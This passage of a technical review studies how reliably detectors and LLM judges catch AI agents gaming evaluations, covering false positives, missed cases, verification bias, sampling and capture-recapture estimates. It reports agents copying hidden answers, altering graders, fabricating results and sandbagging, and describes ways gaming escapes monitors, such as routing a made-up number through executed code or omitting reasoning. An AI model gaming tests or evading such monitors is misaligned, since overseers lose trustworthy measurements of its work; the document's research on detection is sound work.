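Transluce spot-checked its results but doesn't report what share of its flags people upheld. The most informative human-checked figure for agent runs without planted gaming comes from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 runs on METR's software and research tasks and flagged 27. METR staff reviewed all 27 and upheld 14, a precision of 52%. If the monitor missed few cases, there were about 370 runs without gaming, and the 13 false flags imply a false-positive rate near 3.5%. Even at that low rate, almost half the flags were wrong, because only about 4% of the runs contained confirmed gaming.

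METR also searched 51 runs for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The monitor flagged seven runs, and reviewers rejected all seven flags. By contrast, Sediqin and colleagues checked their gaming detector's verdicts by hand for two agents on professional tasks and five agents on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, and confirmed them all.

| Search | Runs | Flags | Upheld | Precision |
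|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, gaming by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 385 | 27 | 14 | 52% |
| METR, sandbagging by the same model | 51 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Gabor and colleagues, held-out tests | 462 | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| Sediqin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Sediqin and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 49 | 49 | 100% |
| Sediqin and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 330 | 24 | 24 | 100% |

Prevalence explains part of the contrast, since the detector found gaming in half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on the professional tasks. It can't explain the result on Terminal-Bench, where the detector flagged only 7% of runs. A false-positive rate of 5% would have put about 15 honest runs among those flags. The cautious voting rule and a narrow definition of gaming probably helped. Sediqin and colleagues count an answer as gamed if it has no traceable calculation or legitimate source behind it, which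 a reviewer can verify from the transcript without judging the agent's intent. The narrow definition also causes the detector to miss some gaming. When they planted answers that executed code had written, it caught only 2 of 45.

How much careful review matters depends on how a flag affects the score. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis has scored flagged Terminal-Bench attempts as zero in its Coding Agent Index since August 2026. Under such a rule, an honest success that is wrongly flagged counts as a failure. METR also counts confirmed gaming as failure when it estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the 14 confirmed runs as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes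 to 2 hours 45 minutes.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how flagged runs were scored. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if the detected gaming runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding them left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. A few wrong flags on long tasks could therefore change the published result considerably.

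### A detection rate above zero

A detection rate above zero does not establish that the agent gamed the test if no one has reviewed the flags. If a detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its errors in different runs are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 honest runs. An evaluator who knows the false-positive rate can subtract the expected number of false alarms, but a few flags may still be compatible with no gaming. METR's search for sandbagging flagged seven runs, 14% of those searched, but none was confirmed.

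A flag may also correctly identify a trick that had no effect on the score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) looks for three known tricks in submitted programs, such as code that makes every comparison with the expected answer come out equal. The trick might never run, or the program might have passed without it. A stricter test that blocks the tricks can also mislead, because it can reject a program for unrelated reasons, so the study combines the code search with the stricter test. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* likewise confirms a case only if it can trace the manipulation of the test to a specific action, and marks cases with missing evidence "unknown" for people to review. Fifty unreviewed flags in 1,000 runs may all be detector errors, so they are weaker evidence that the agent ever tried to game the test than one confirmed attempt.

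## False negatives: how gaming escapes a detector

A wrongly flagged run at least appears in the list of flags, where a reviewer can find the mistake. A missed gaming run stays among the unflagged runs, which people rarely read. Suppose that an agent finds a file of expected answers, copies them into its submission and passes. Six things must happen before this run adds one to the published count of gaming:

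1. The copying leaves a trace in what the evaluation software records.
2. The detector reads the part of the record that contains the trace.
3. The detector recognises the copying as a way around the task.
4. The detector's instructions or answer form have a category for it.
5. The suspicion score reaches the threshold.
6. The verdict gets through any voting, review and tallying, and reaches the report.

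Each step can lose some of the gaming runs that reach it, so the share detected overall is the product of the shares kept at each step. The table uses invented rates to show what happens to 100 gaming runs at each step.

| Step | Share of runs that pass it | Gaming runs left |
|---|---|---|
| Trace recorded | 80% | 80 |
| Trace read | 80% | 64 |
| Gaming recognised | 90% | 58 |
| Category available | 100% | 58 |
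| Score above threshold | 80% | 46 |
| Verdict reported | 100% | 46 |

Each step misses at most a fifth of the gaming runs that reach it, but the whole procedure finds only about 46% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46). Multiplying the rates is valid only if each was measured on runs that passed the previous steps. If the runs with faint traces are also the hardest to recognise, several steps would miss the same runs, and multiplying rates measured separately on all runs would overstate the total loss.

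A test that covers only the later steps makes the detector look better than it is. If every run in the calibration set has a complete record, and the detector reads all of it, the measured sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which doesn't account for the 36 runs lost earlier. A better judge can't recover those runs, so even with perfect recognition and scoring, the procedure would find only 64 of the 100. If any one step lets nothing through, the count is zero regardless of the other steps.

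### Evidence outside the transcript

Some gaming leaves little or no trace in the agent's transcript. *BenchShield* describes a task in which the agent must write a program that generates movements for a simulated walking robot. One agent's program altered the grader's model of the robot so that almost any movement would pass. It did this only when the grader ran it, after the agent had finished, so a log of the agent's actions contains only edits to its own files. The evidence is in the program's text and revision history.

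In another task, the agent must work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent worked this out from the data, while another downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both submissions passed. Here the transcript does contain evidence of the gaming, but a detector that reads only the submitted file would miss the gaming because the file does not record where the answer came from.

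The *BenchShield* team drew 456 runs from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks, and human annotators found gaming in 314 of those 456. The annotators used the transcript to see what the agent attempted, the grader's source code to see which attempts could affect the score, the outcome record to see whether any did, and the task's configuration to see whether the environment made gaming possible.

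To test how well gaming can be detected from the transcript alone, the team gave a language model each run's task description, transcript and outcome, but no records from the host system. The model judged each run three times, and the majority verdict was used. It missed 65% of the gaming runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. These percentages fit a sample of 40 runs of each kind, with 26 gaming runs missed and 25 honest runs flagged. With those counts, the model judged 29 of the 80 runs correctly, or 36%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

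The sample is small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 50% for the sensitivity of 35%, about 47% to 76% for the false-positive rate, and about 27% to 47% for the accuracy over all 80 runs. The accuracy interval excludes 50%, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain accuracy below that level. But the runs come from only 26 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

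*BenchShield* concludes that the transcript alone carries too little signal. That would explain an accuracy near 50%, but a judge that does clearly worse must be reacting to something more common in the honest runs than in the gaming ones. This could easily happen with difficult cases. For example, one agent might inspect the grader, decide against exploiting it and solve the task properly, while another games the grader in a way that looks like routine work to anyone who doesn't know what the grader reads. A judge that goes by suspicious-looking commands would flag the first agent and clear the second. This explanation is a guess, because *BenchShield* doesn't break down the errors by cause.

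The result also doesn't show that transcripts are useless in general. The judge that Bercovich and colleagues used on command-line tasks read only transcripts and reached an AUROC of 0.97. However, the agents in those gaming runs had been instructed to game the test, and the judge could see those instructions, which probably made detection much easier.

*BenchShield* reports an accuracy of 96% with evidence from the host system, but this figure comes from a different set of 144 runs and excludes the 18 on which the detector abstained. The detector was right on 121 of the other 126. Of the 60 gaming runs, it identified 50, cleared two and abstained on eight. If every abstention counts as an error, the accuracy is 84% and the sensitivity 83%.

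These runs were probably easier too. The gaming runs replayed known exploits. Some of the honest runs were the tasks' own reference solutions, and in the others the agent was guided towards an honest solution. The difference between 36% and 96% therefore doesn't measure what host records add. Measuring that would require giving both detectors the same runs. The robot example is better evidence that the records matter, because its action log contains no violation.

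### What the detector is given to read

A detector can miss gaming that was fully recorded if it receives only part of the record, or none of it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, so it would have missed any gaming in those runs.

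Detectors can also miss gaming in long transcripts. In the *BenchShield* corpus, the median first attempt at gaming came 60% of the way through the run, so a detector that read only the first half of each transcript would miss the first attempt in most cases. A detector that reads the whole transcript may still miss it. Kezendirane cites a finding by Martin and Roger (2026) that leading models miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of harmless activity come first. Those actions were not gaming, but finding one short exploit in a long run is much the same task.

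Tests of detectors often leave out the longest runs. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of gaming and honest responses and tested six inexpensive language models as judges on six of the datasets. It excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so its results don't show how well the judges would do on longer ones.

They also tried a common remedy for long texts, in which one model picks out the suspicious passages and a judge then reads only those. On a fixed set of 800 responses, the judge Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 when it read the full text and 0.958 when it read only passages it had picked itself. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked the passages, the same judge's AUROC fell to 0.879 because those passages left out some of the evidence.

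The agent's written reasoning is often the most informative part of a transcript, because the agent may say outright that it will exploit the test. Bercovich and colleagues measured how much their judge depends on this reasoning. They prepared three versions of 3,632 gaming runs and compared the judge's scores on them with its scores on 2,352 honest runs. For each version, they set the threshold so that the judge flagged 5% of the honest runs.

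| What the judge sees of the gaming runs | AUROC | Average suspicion score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction to game the test | 0.968 | 0.96 | 82% |
| Instruction removed, reasoning reworded to avoid explicit mentions of gaming | 0.947 | 0.91 | 62% |
| Instruction and all the agent's comments removed, only actions and their results left | 0.917 | 0.82 | 44% |

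The actions are the same in all three versions, but the number of missed gaming runs rises from about 640 to more than 2,000. The AUROC and the average score fall only moderately. Even without any reasoning, gaming runs score 0.82 on average, compared with 0.18 for honest runs. Sensitivity falls much more because the threshold must be high enough to leave 95% of honest runs unflagged, and many gaming runs now score just below it.

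The first row is too favourable a baseline for ordinary evaluations, because real agents' transcripts don't usually contain an instruction to game the test. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* reports that a classifier that only counts the words in the first two steps reaches an AUROC of about 0.97 on these runs. The fall from 82% to 62% therefore reflects the loss of both this giveaway and the explicit reasoning.

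The 62% in the middle row is only a rough figure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* found that 1,246 of the reworded runs (34%) still revealed that someone had told the agent to game the test. After dropping these, it reran the judge on 223 gaming runs and 219 honest ones. Sensitivity should have fallen, since the judge had lost another clue, but it rose to the 71% quoted in the first section. The rerun used a smaller selection of runs, and the software around the judge may have differed. The 5% threshold also depends on the scores of about 11 of the 219 honest runs.

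A more serious limitation is that Bercovich and colleagues left the honest runs unaltered in all three conditions, so the last row compares gaming runs without reasoning to honest runs with it. If an agent wrote no reasoning, its honest runs would also have none, and nobody knows how the judge would score them. Honest work may look more suspicious without an explanation, in which case the threshold would have to rise and the sensitivity would fall below 44%.

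*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained and tested a version of its small classifier on gaming and honest runs with the reasoning removed. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this version caught 23% of the gaming runs, while the original caught 83% at the same rate. The gaming runs it missed consisted mostly of ordinary commands that also appear in honest runs. Actions alone therefore provide some evidence of gaming, but much less than actions and reasoning together, at least for a classifier of this size.

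Quan and colleagues also removed the reasoning from both gaming and honest responses, and the effect depended on the judge. The AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, while that of GPT-5 Nano stayed at 0.816. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.779 to 0.849, perhaps because the additional text had confused it more than it helped. Many of these responses were short answers to a single request, so they are not closely comparable to the command-line runs. But the results suggest that an evaluator cannot assume that hiding or showing the reasoning will affect their judge the way it affected someone else's.

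### Reading without recognising

A judge can mistake gaming for ordinary work even when it has all the evidence. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* with TRACE, a set of 517 artificial coding sessions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and three software engineers checked. Gaming occurs in 268 of them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, reached a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read the sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

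The paper's introduction describes the 63% as the share of gaming that the model detected, but its definition of the measure is different. "Detection Rate" here means macro F1. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Macro F1 is usually the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the gaming runs and one for finding the honest runs. Very different detectors can have the same macro F1. The table shows some that would score 63% on a set of 268 gaming and 249 honest runs. It also includes a detector that never flags anything.

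| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 63% |
| 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 90% | 60% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 33% |

A detector that flags nothing still scores 33%, because it gets all the honest runs right. GPT-5.2's 45% on single sessions is not far above that. If the model made no false accusations, this score would correspond to a sensitivity of only about 12%. Deshpande and colleagues don't give its actual sensitivity. They do say that Claude Opus 4.5, as a judge, had 100% precision and very low sensitivity, so an evaluator who checked only its flags would have found no mistakes.

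Gaming is easier to detect when runs are compared, because an unusual shortcut stands out next to other runs. Claude Opus 4.5's macro F1 was 34 percentage points higher when it read ten sessions together than when it judged each one separately. Most of the detectors discussed so far judge each run separately.

Deshpande and colleagues also conclude that models struggle with gaming that requires an understanding of context. They distinguish mechanical exploits, such as altering a test, from ones that satisfy the wording of a requirement but defeat its purpose. But they base this conclusion on the Match Rate, another F1 score, which measures how well the judge names the type of gaming once it has detected it. The Match Rate ranges from about 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical exploits and from 0 to 0.4 for context-dependent ones. A judge could get the same low score by flagging every context-dependent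 case and describing them all badly. The figures therefore show that judges misdescribe such gaming, but they don't show how often judges miss it.

The better evidence on misses comes from the judges' explanations. Deshpande and colleagues examined 34 randomly chosen sessions for each model and found three recurring mistakes. The judge often treated the user's acceptance of a solution as proof that nothing was wrong. It was similarly lenient when the agent openly mentioned a weakness in its own work. It also often classified poor solutions as bad engineering rather than gaming, even after the researchers made the instructions more specific.

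The last of these may partly be a disagreement about definitions. TRACE counts needlessly slow code and excessive comments as types of gaming, but such code games a test only if the test rewards it, for example by scoring the number of comments. A judge that calls slow code poor engineering may interpret the session correctly but apply a narrower definition of gaming. A clearer definition might remove this kind of false negative, which better recognition wouldn't do.

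Judges also do worse on realistic agent runs than on simple examples. Quan and colleagues compared results on TRACE and MALT, which contain long sessions with tool use, with results on their other four sources. For the four strongest judges that covered all six sources, sensitivity was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on TRACE and MALT. If one of these judges had a sensitivity of 90% on short examples, it might therefore reach only 62% to 65% on agent runs. The cause is unclear because the two groups of sources differ in length, format, types of gaming and labelling.

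Accuracy also varied with the type of gaming. The same four judges correctly classified 98% to 100% of responses about direct tampering with the reward calculation, but only 54% to 72% of those about manipulation of the surrounding environment, such as the state of the test program, though there were at most 43 examples of the latter. In a related result from Bercovich and colleagues, rewording the agents' reasoning lowered the AUROC most, by 0.03 to 0.04, for exploits that closely resemble legitimate work, such as a trivial method that happens to pass.

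### Noticed but not counted

Sometimes the judge describes the gaming correctly and still doesn't flag it. Kezendirane, whose order-matching task appeared in the previous section, scripted 25 runs with a trick that no prompt mentioned. The agent completed orders that the task did not ask for, which raised the share of orders marked complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged each run four times, with two prompts and two amounts of evidence. It flagged none of the runs, although 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work.

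One of the prompts limited manipulation to two listed actions, so Gemini was only following its instructions when it used that prompt. The other defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without corresponding progress. This definition clearly covers the trick, but Gemini treated the trick as an incomplete task. A judge may therefore fail to apply even a broad definition to an unfamiliar case. All 25 runs came from the same script, so the result shows one blind spot but doesn't measure how often the judge would miss new tricks in general.

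The smaller Llama 8B did flag all 25 runs. When given only the log of actions, it also cleared 25 similar honest failures. But its explanations described the agent removing required orders, which had not happened in any of the runs. A reviewer who checked the explanations against the log might well have rejected all the flags, even though they were correct.

Kezendirane also saw middling suspicion scores alongside explanations that named the manipulation. If the threshold is above the score, the run counts as clean despite the explanation.

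Training a detector can improve its ranking of runs while making some individual scores worse. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of their six sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but some of its mistakes became much more confident. Log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, rose from 0.55 to 1.37. In practice, the detector will miss a gaming run that scores near zero, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag most honest runs.

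*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a chat agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge passes or fails each conversation on three qualities: how well the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's tone, and how well it personalised the service. The judge can also write a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decides whether the conversation passes. Defects are lost after the judge has finished. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

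In another set of 220 conversations, the information was lost in the judge's form. The gate again failed none, but the judge had written bug notes on 125. According to a keyword search, 114 of these notes concerned the contents of the shopping cart or the customer's confirmation of the order. The form had no category for either problem, and in 113 of the 114 cases the judge recorded a failure of brand tone instead. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people identified across several batches were also in areas the form did not cover.

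A better form would not have been enough, because the gate never used the judge's answers. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, does not respond or breaks a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note about quality.

Nobody checked all 125 notes, so they aren't 125 confirmed defects. But the gate would have reported zero whether every note was right or the judge had written none. Zhang and colleagues point out that no statistical correction of that zero could have recovered the defects.

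These were customer service faults, not gaming, but the zero did not depend on the kind of fault the judge described. A search for gaming can also have a judge fill in a form and a script count certain answers. If the form offers only "altered tests" and "hard-coded answers", a judge that detects a leaked solution may put it under the wrong heading or mention it only in a comment. If the script counts only scores of at least 0.85, it leaves out a correct description with a score of 0.6.

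Evaluators can look for missed gaming with little effort by searching the judge's explanations of unflagged runs. Such a search would have found the extra orders in Kezendirane's experiment and more than a hundred notes about carts and confirmations in the coffee-ordering system. A search can't find gaming that the judge never described.

Human reviewers can miss cases too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations without seeing the judge's output. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, but they both flagged only eight of the same conversations. Of the eight that only one reviewer flagged, seven turned out to have real defects. If a reviewer wrongly cleared one in ten of the 46 correctly flagged runs in the invented example at the start of this section, the published count would fall to about 41.

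## Estimating how much a detector misses

Evaluators who check only the runs a detector flags can measure its precision but not its sensitivity, because any gaming it missed is in the runs nobody read. In the invented log from the first section, the detector flags 80 of the 100 gaming runs and 45 of the 900 honest ones. An evaluator who reads only those 125 runs confirms 80 cases of gaming, and would confirm the same 80 whether the other 875 runs contained no gaming or 500 cases of it.

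Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above some threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. If a study leaves out everyone without a biopsy, it overestimates the test's sensitivity and underestimates its specificity, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains.

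The effect can be large. Suppose the evaluator reads all 125 flagged runs and a random tenth of the 875 unflagged ones. On average, that tenth contains 2 gaming runs and 85.5 honest ones. Calculating from only the runs that were read gives a sensitivity of 80/82, or 98%, and a specificity of 85.5/130.5, or 66%. The true figures are 80% and 95%. The evaluator can correct the error by counting each unflagged run they read as ten, which restores the 20 missed gaming runs and the 855 honest ones. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction of this kind for medical tests. It works only if a run's chance of being read depended solely on the detector's verdict. If reviewers had picked unflagged runs that looked odd, multiplying by ten would overstate the number of missed gaming runs.

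Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of heart disease tests. Evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem when they check only the cases a detector flagged, because this can't reveal the cases it missed. In *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, the GSO detector's developers tuned it by checking hundreds of cases it had flagged. Sediqin and colleagues checked flagged cases by hand and confirmed every one they checked.

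### Misses that only other detectors reveal

Gabor and colleagues compared seven LLM judges on 308 programs, one by Codex and one by Claude Code for each of their 154 problems. They reviewed a case by hand if any judge or automatic test flagged it, or if GPT-5 called the program heuristic and it passed every test. This gave them 27 cases. They spot-checked an unstated number of the remaining programs and assumed the rest were honest.

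| Judge | Programs flagged | Misses, sound tests | Misses, faulty tests | False positives, sound tests | False positives, faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

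A miss in this table is a gaming program that the judge cleared but another judge or the automatic tests caught. If all seven judges and the automatic tests missed a gaming program, it counts as honest for every judge.

Gabor and colleagues report 12 gaming programs, which makes GPT-5's false-negative rate 2 in 12, or 16.7%. But their counts of flagged programs are consistent only with 11. For example, GPT-5 flagged 12 programs, three of them false positives, so it caught nine gaming programs and missed two. Their breakdown by agent also gives 11, five by Codex and six by Claude Code. With 11 gaming programs, GPT-5's false-negative rate is 2 in 11, or 18.2%.

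Undiscovered cases would lower this figure quickly. At least 281 of the 308 programs were not among the reviewed cases. If three of them (about 1%) contained gaming, GPT-5 would have caught 9 of 14, or 64%. If 14 of them (5%) did, it would have caught 9 of 25, or 36%. Gabor and colleagues consider it unlikely that many illegitimate programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests and were missed by the judges. This is plausible for successful gaming, but a failed attempt can go undiscovered without passing any tests, as long as the judges miss it.

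### Reading a random sample of unflagged runs

The most direct way to look for misses is to read some unflagged runs, chosen at random. The share of gaming in the sample, multiplied by the number of unflagged runs, estimates the number of misses:

sensitivity ≈ confirmed flags / (confirmed flags + share of gaming in the sample × unflagged runs)

Suppose the evaluator in the invented log reads 100 of the 875 unflagged runs and finds gaming in two. Scaled up to all 875, that is about 17.5 misses. With 80 gaming runs detected, the estimated sensitivity is 80/97.5, or 82%, close to the true 80%. However, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged runs that contain gaming is 0.2% to 7%, so the number of misses could be anywhere from 2 to 62 and the sensitivity anywhere from 56% to 97%. The simulation study on verification bias is about this situation, in which there are few false negatives.

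METR took a small sample of this kind in a 2025 pilot with OpenAI. It wrote a classifier that read the task instructions, o3's reasoning and its answer, and estimated how likely they were to contain gaming. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 earlier queries from METR to o3, then gave METR the 15 with the highest scores and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about gaming, but didn't report what it found in the other 10.

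Even if all ten were clean, the detector could have missed many cases. If a share p of the remaining 2,737 queries contained gaming, the chance of drawing ten clean ones would be (1 − p)^10. This falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so ten clean queries rule out only larger shares, at 95% confidence. About 700 cases could still have gone unnoticed, and the 15 top-scoring queries would then be only 2% of all gaming cases. With 300 clean queries, the limit would be 1%, or about 27 unnoticed cases, and the top 15 would be at least 36% of all gaming cases. If one of METR's ten did contain gaming, the estimated number of missed cases would be about 274.

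A purely random sample wastes much of the reviewers' time when gaming is rare. Reading more of the suspicious runs helps, as long as every run has some chance of selection and the evaluator corrects for the unequal chances. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses in this way to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small minimum chance means that low-scoring items can still be selected. The system weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the estimate doesn't depend on the risk scores being right.

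Suppose that 100 of the 875 unflagged runs score just below the threshold and contain 15 of the 20 misses, while the other 775 contain five. A reviewer who reads 100 unflagged runs at random finds about two misses on average. Reading 40 at random from the near-threshold group and 60 from the rest would find about six. To estimate the total, the reviewer then counts each miss found in the near-threshold group as 2.5 misses and each one found in the rest as about 13. The typical error of the estimate falls from about 12 misses to about 9. Most of the remaining error comes from the five low-scoring misses, which are still hard to find.

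### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors that search the same runs can reveal each other's misses. METR compared its check of high scores with an LLM monitor on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)'s RE-Bench runs. Both methods found the same two real cases of gaming. The monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more, for a total of five.

These counts also allow an estimate of how many cases both detectors missed. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the score check found, which suggests a sensitivity of two thirds. If it caught two thirds of all the gaming runs, its four detections imply a total of six:

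total ≈ (found by detector A × found by detector B) / found by both = (4 × 3) / 2 = 6

One gaming run would then have escaped both detectors. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals from one catch, release them and count the marked ones in the next. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares it with other ways of estimating how many faulty items two imperfect inspectors have overlooked. The method requires the number of items each inspector found alone and the number both found, so an evaluator who publishes only each detector's total should also publish how many runs both detectors flagged.

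With only five cases, a single detection can change the estimate much. If the score check had missed one of the two cases both detectors caught, the estimate would be (4 × 2)/1, or eight. If it had caught one more of the monitor's cases, the estimate would be (4 × 4)/3, or about five. People must also confirm the cases first, as METR did here, because a false alarm by one detector looks like a miss by the other and inflates the estimate.

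Shared blind spots cause a more serious error. The formula assumes that a run which one detector catches is no easier for the other to catch than any other gaming run. In practice, both detectors tend to catch blatant gaming and miss subtle gaming. Suppose that 20 runs contain gaming, ten blatant and ten subtle, and that each detector catches 90% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. On average:

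| | Blatant (10) | Subtle (10) | Total (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by detector A | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Found by detector B | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Found by at least one | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.8 |

The formula gives (10 × 10)/8.2, or about 12. The evaluator would conclude that the two detectors had found nearly everything, when they had missed eight of the 20 cases. A type of gaming that neither can detect adds nothing to any of the counts, so the estimate leaves it out.

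METR's two methods use different evidence, the score and the transcript, so they probably share fewer mistakes than two language models that read the same transcript. In the test by Deshpande and colleagues, all the judges wrongly flagged the same 3.5% of the honest sessions. If just three judges each wrongly flagged 10% of honest sessions and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly flag only 0.1% of them. The judges therefore probably misread the same things, unless those sessions were mislabeled.

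The formula can also overestimate the total if the two detectors rarely catch the same run, for example because one is good at finding leaked answers and the other at finding altered tests. METR's five cases are too few to show whether its estimate is too high or too low. METR concluded only that its published counts of gaming might be considerable underestimates.

### Planting cases

An evaluator who inserts gaming into runs knows how many cases the detector should find. Sediqin and colleagues took runs that their detector had cleared and inserted the correct answer without an honest calculation behind it. The detector caught 36 of the 38 answers that had no source in the run (95%, confidence interval 82% to 99%). It caught only 2 of the 45 answers that executed code had written (4%, confidence interval 1% to 15%).

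The detector accepts an answer that appears in the output of a command, so an agent can evade it by putting a made-up number in a script and running the script. Sediqin and colleagues state this limitation when they describe the method, and the planted cases show how large it is.

Planted cases measure sensitivity only to the kinds of gaming the evaluator thought of. They can also be easier to notice than real ones if the inserted text doesn't fit the rest of the run. *Aligning Autoresearch*, which planted gaming in transcripts of research agents, took precautions against both problems. Its team listed eight types of gaming, such as fabricating results, altering the grader and leaving out unfavourable results. GLM-5.2, a language model, inserted commands of these types and changed the later outputs that the commands would have affected. Two other models checked each edited transcript, and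 people decided the cases where the models disagreed.

The team planted cases because natural ones were scarce. Agents rarely gamed the tasks when the instructions prohibited it, and they used only a few methods when they did. The set has 128 transcripts with planted gaming and 41 with natural gaming. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the natural ones for people to check, so they include only gaming that this model could recognise. Even so, the best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found on average only 73% of the gaming commands in a transcript. Half the transcripts contain at most one gaming command, and the median transcript has 264 commands in total. A monitor that finds one of three gaming commands in a run has still caught the run, so the 73% is not a sensitivity per run.

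An evaluator can also plant only the opportunity to game and let the agent decide whether to take it. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents tables of artificial data and asked them to predict one column. Agents could score their programs repeatedly on a public test set. A second, hidden dataset lacked the shortcut present in the public data, so programs that relied on the shortcut did much worse there.

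In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and every entity in the public test set also appears in the training data. The features explain 40% of the variation in the target, the entity explains another 40%, and the rest is noise. A program that uses only the features can therefore explain at most 40% on either the public or the hidden test set. A program that looks up the same entity's other rows can explain almost 80% on the public set, but it loses this advantage on the hidden set, where all the entities are new. In another task, public test rows have near-copies in the training data. In the last task, each label is set by a coin flip, so no program can score above 50% without cheating, except by luck.

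Across seven agents, the two LLM judges classified 57% of runs as gaming on average. On the tasks that measure prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden results was 1.005 for runs judged to be gaming and 0.012 for the others. Such a gap could help measure how often a detector that reads only transcripts misses gaming. Prasad and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't validate these judges, because the judges had seen the hidden scores.

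A score gap also misses some gaming. On the coin-flip task, agents often read the public test labels and used them to choose between models, which their instructions forbade. The judges were told to count this as gaming only if the submitted program benefited from the leak, so an evaluator interested in all attempts would record more cases. By contrast, looking up an entity's other rows is a normal technique if the same entities will appear in later use. Under the prompt that only asked for the best score, it is debatable whether this was gaming.

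### Testing on a labelled set

An evaluator can test a detector on runs that people have already labelled, instead of planting gaming. METR built MALT for this purpose, a set of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. In 103 of the transcripts, a model gamed the task without being told to. METR found these through unusual scores, keyword searches and automatic classification, then checked each one by hand. People also read 1,014 ordinary runs and confirmed that they were harmless.

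Another 8,229 runs are presumed harmless, but people did not review them. Based on the runs that people did review, METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, which is about 490 runs. Some of these may not be gaming, because MALT also labels other behaviour, such as giving up early. But 490 is almost five times the number of known natural gaming runs, so METR tested its monitors only on reviewed runs.

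The monitors read each transcript in pieces, with its first five messages repeated in every piece, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR then set the threshold so that 5% of harmless runs were flagged, roughly as many as its staff could review during an evaluation. At this threshold, the best detection rate was 87% for gaming and 78% for sandbagging. Many of the sandbagging runs came from models that METR had told to underperform. METR had tried the same approach with gaming, but it didn't work well.

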